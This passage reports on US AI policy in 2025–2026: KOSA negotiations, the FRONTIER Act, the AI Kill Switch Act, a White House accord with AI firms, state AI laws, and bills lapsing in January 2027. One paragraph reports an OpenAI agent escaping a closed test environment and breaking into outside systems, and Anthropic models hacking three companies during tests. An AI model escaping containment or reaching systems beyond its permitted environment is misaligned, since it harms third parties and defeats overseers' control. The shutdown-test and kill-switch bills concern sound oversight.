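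Blackburn's relationship with Cruz, whose committee would handle KOSA, was another difficulty. Her withdrawal from their moratorium compromise in 2025 had a "serious chilling effect" on the relationship, according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*. On 20 July Trump met both senators in the Oval Office but did not endorse the package, Duball reports. Early accounts described Cruz as wary of its chances in the Senate, while a later one said he would back it. Only 33 days remained that year on which both chambers planned to meet.

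Bereaved parents in the group ParentsSOS asked Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, to take up KOSA unchanged. Lau and colleagues report that the parents wanted to keep both its duty of care and its protection for state laws. On 5 August the committee approved an amended KOSA as one of four separate children's bills, rather than in a package that traded it for preemption. This improved KOSA's prospects but weakened Blackburn's bargaining position, because the White House had been offering to support KOSA in return for preemption, and the bill could now advance without that trade.

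### Bills and talks from July to October

Safety incidents changed the debate over the summer. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

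Obernolte, Trahan and the four other sponsors of the June draft introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as H.R. 9925. Unlike Blackburn's draft, it can therefore receive a committee vote. Its stated purpose is to provide federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, whereas the preemption clause in their June draft applied only to development. The bill would displace state laws on deployment only if its preemption clause covered them or if a company could not comply with both sets of rules.

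Other members offered narrower bills, Lau and colleagues report:

- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.
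- The CHAT Act 2.0, from Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, would protect minors who use companion chatbots.

Blackburn's Title VI would provide for tests of whether a system resists being shut down. The Kill Switch Act would complement it, because a shutdown mechanism is of little use unless someone has checked that the model cannot get around it.

In September, senators from both parties discussed a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Blocking a model would go beyond Title VI, and Congress would have to define "unsafe". That month, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

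The October discussion included a framework from Cantwell. She was already the lead sponsor of two bills in Blackburn's draft, neither of which depends on broad preemption: the Future of AI Innovation Act (Title IX, on voluntary standards) and the COPIED Act (Title XIV, on content labels).

**The administration's alternative.** In March the White House had said it did not want a new federal body to make AI rules. Bloomberg reported that by mid-July the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates stockbrokers under government supervision. On 29 September Trump announced that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord providing for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*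 (2026).

An accord can take effect faster than a bill, but like the December order, it cannot preempt state law. Trump's accord let the administration respond to public concern about safety but left its dispute with the states unresolved.

### State laws and the December order in 2026

States passed their own AI laws without waiting for Congress. New York completed the RAISE Act in March, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May. In June, the Associated Press reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to. On 6 July, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which made Illinois the third large state with its own law on frontier AI.

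AI companies disagreed over how to respond. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the Illinois act and has backed successively stronger state bills. OpenAI has promoted aligning states around a common baseline, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". If enough large states adopted the same rules, a developer would have something close to a national standard without an act of Congress. But a single state legislature could end that uniformity by adding a stricter duty.

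The administration campaigned against state AI laws through federal legislation, the December order and direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Because agencies had missed the order's deadlines, states with AI laws were in what Faegre Drinker (2026) called a "holding pattern" as of 1 April. Without the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, a state could not tell whether it risked losing broadband money.

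The Justice Department backed xAI in court against Colorado and then Minnesota. Colorado's legislature replaced the state's act before the case there produced a ruling on whether the act was lawful.

Colorado's 2024 act was gone within six months of the order, which is the best evidence that federal pressure worked. But the state's lawmakers had been struggling with the act long before the order and had postponed it in August 2025 after objections from businesses and the governor. The lawsuit may have hastened a retreat already under way. In Illinois, the governor signed a new law despite the threat of lawsuits and lost funding.

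### The November elections and the proposals that followed

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January 2027, when they will gain the power to decide which bills reach the floor. Cruz will then lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. House Democrats had discussed forming a bipartisan group on AI if they won, according to press reports cited by Duball.

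The new majority will still need Republican support, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and Trump can veto whatever passes, including a repeal of the December order. After January, Trump will no longer have a Republican Congress to pass preemption, so a deal would have to offer Democrats federal protections that they value more than the state powers they give up.

Two proposals of 19 November offered different terms from the June House draft. Trahan's revisions and an outline of a bill called the SAFE AI Act would both keep stricter state laws. In June, Trahan had supported a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Her change may partly reflect the bargaining power Democrats gained in the election, but she had also faced months of criticism from AI safety groups.

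A federal floor of this kind would set a minimum standard in states that have no AI law, but it would not give companies the single set of rules many of them have lobbied for. It is closer to what Blackburn's draft does for children's safety and chatbots than to what Trump asked for in December. A Republican who disliked Trahan's revisions because they leave stricter state laws in force would have the same objection to Titles IV and V of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

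### What lapses in January

Bills that have not become law expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one, the 119th, ends at noon on 3 January 2027. A sponsor who wants to continue must introduce the bill again under a new number, and neither committee votes nor passage by one chamber carries over. The Senate passed KOSA in July 2024, but the bill expired with the previous Congress, so Blackburn and Blumenthal had to reintroduce it in 2025. KOSA's committee approval in August 2026 and the House's passage of the KIDS Act in June will lapse in the same way unless both chambers agree on a text first.

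In the remaining weeks, Congress could take the familiar route of adding some AI measures to the must-pass annual defence bill without passing the rest. In June the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Dick Durbin of Illinois, filed online safety measures as amendments to that bill, Axios reported. One would address sexually explicit deepfakes, and another would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material. The bill could also include preemption, although negotiators rejected that idea in 2025.

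The March draft appears never to have been introduced as a bill, so it has no official status to lose when this Congress ends. Any senator can introduce its text in the new Congress, or reintroduce the separate bills that Blackburn combined to make it. Some of those bills will need new lead sponsors. Durbin, who sponsored the AI LEAD Act and joined the bill to repeal Section 230, is retiring. KOSA will lose Blackburn, its lead Republican, though Blumenthal remains. Blackburn will be a senator for the first 13 days of the new Congress, long enough to introduce the draft but not to take it through a committee.
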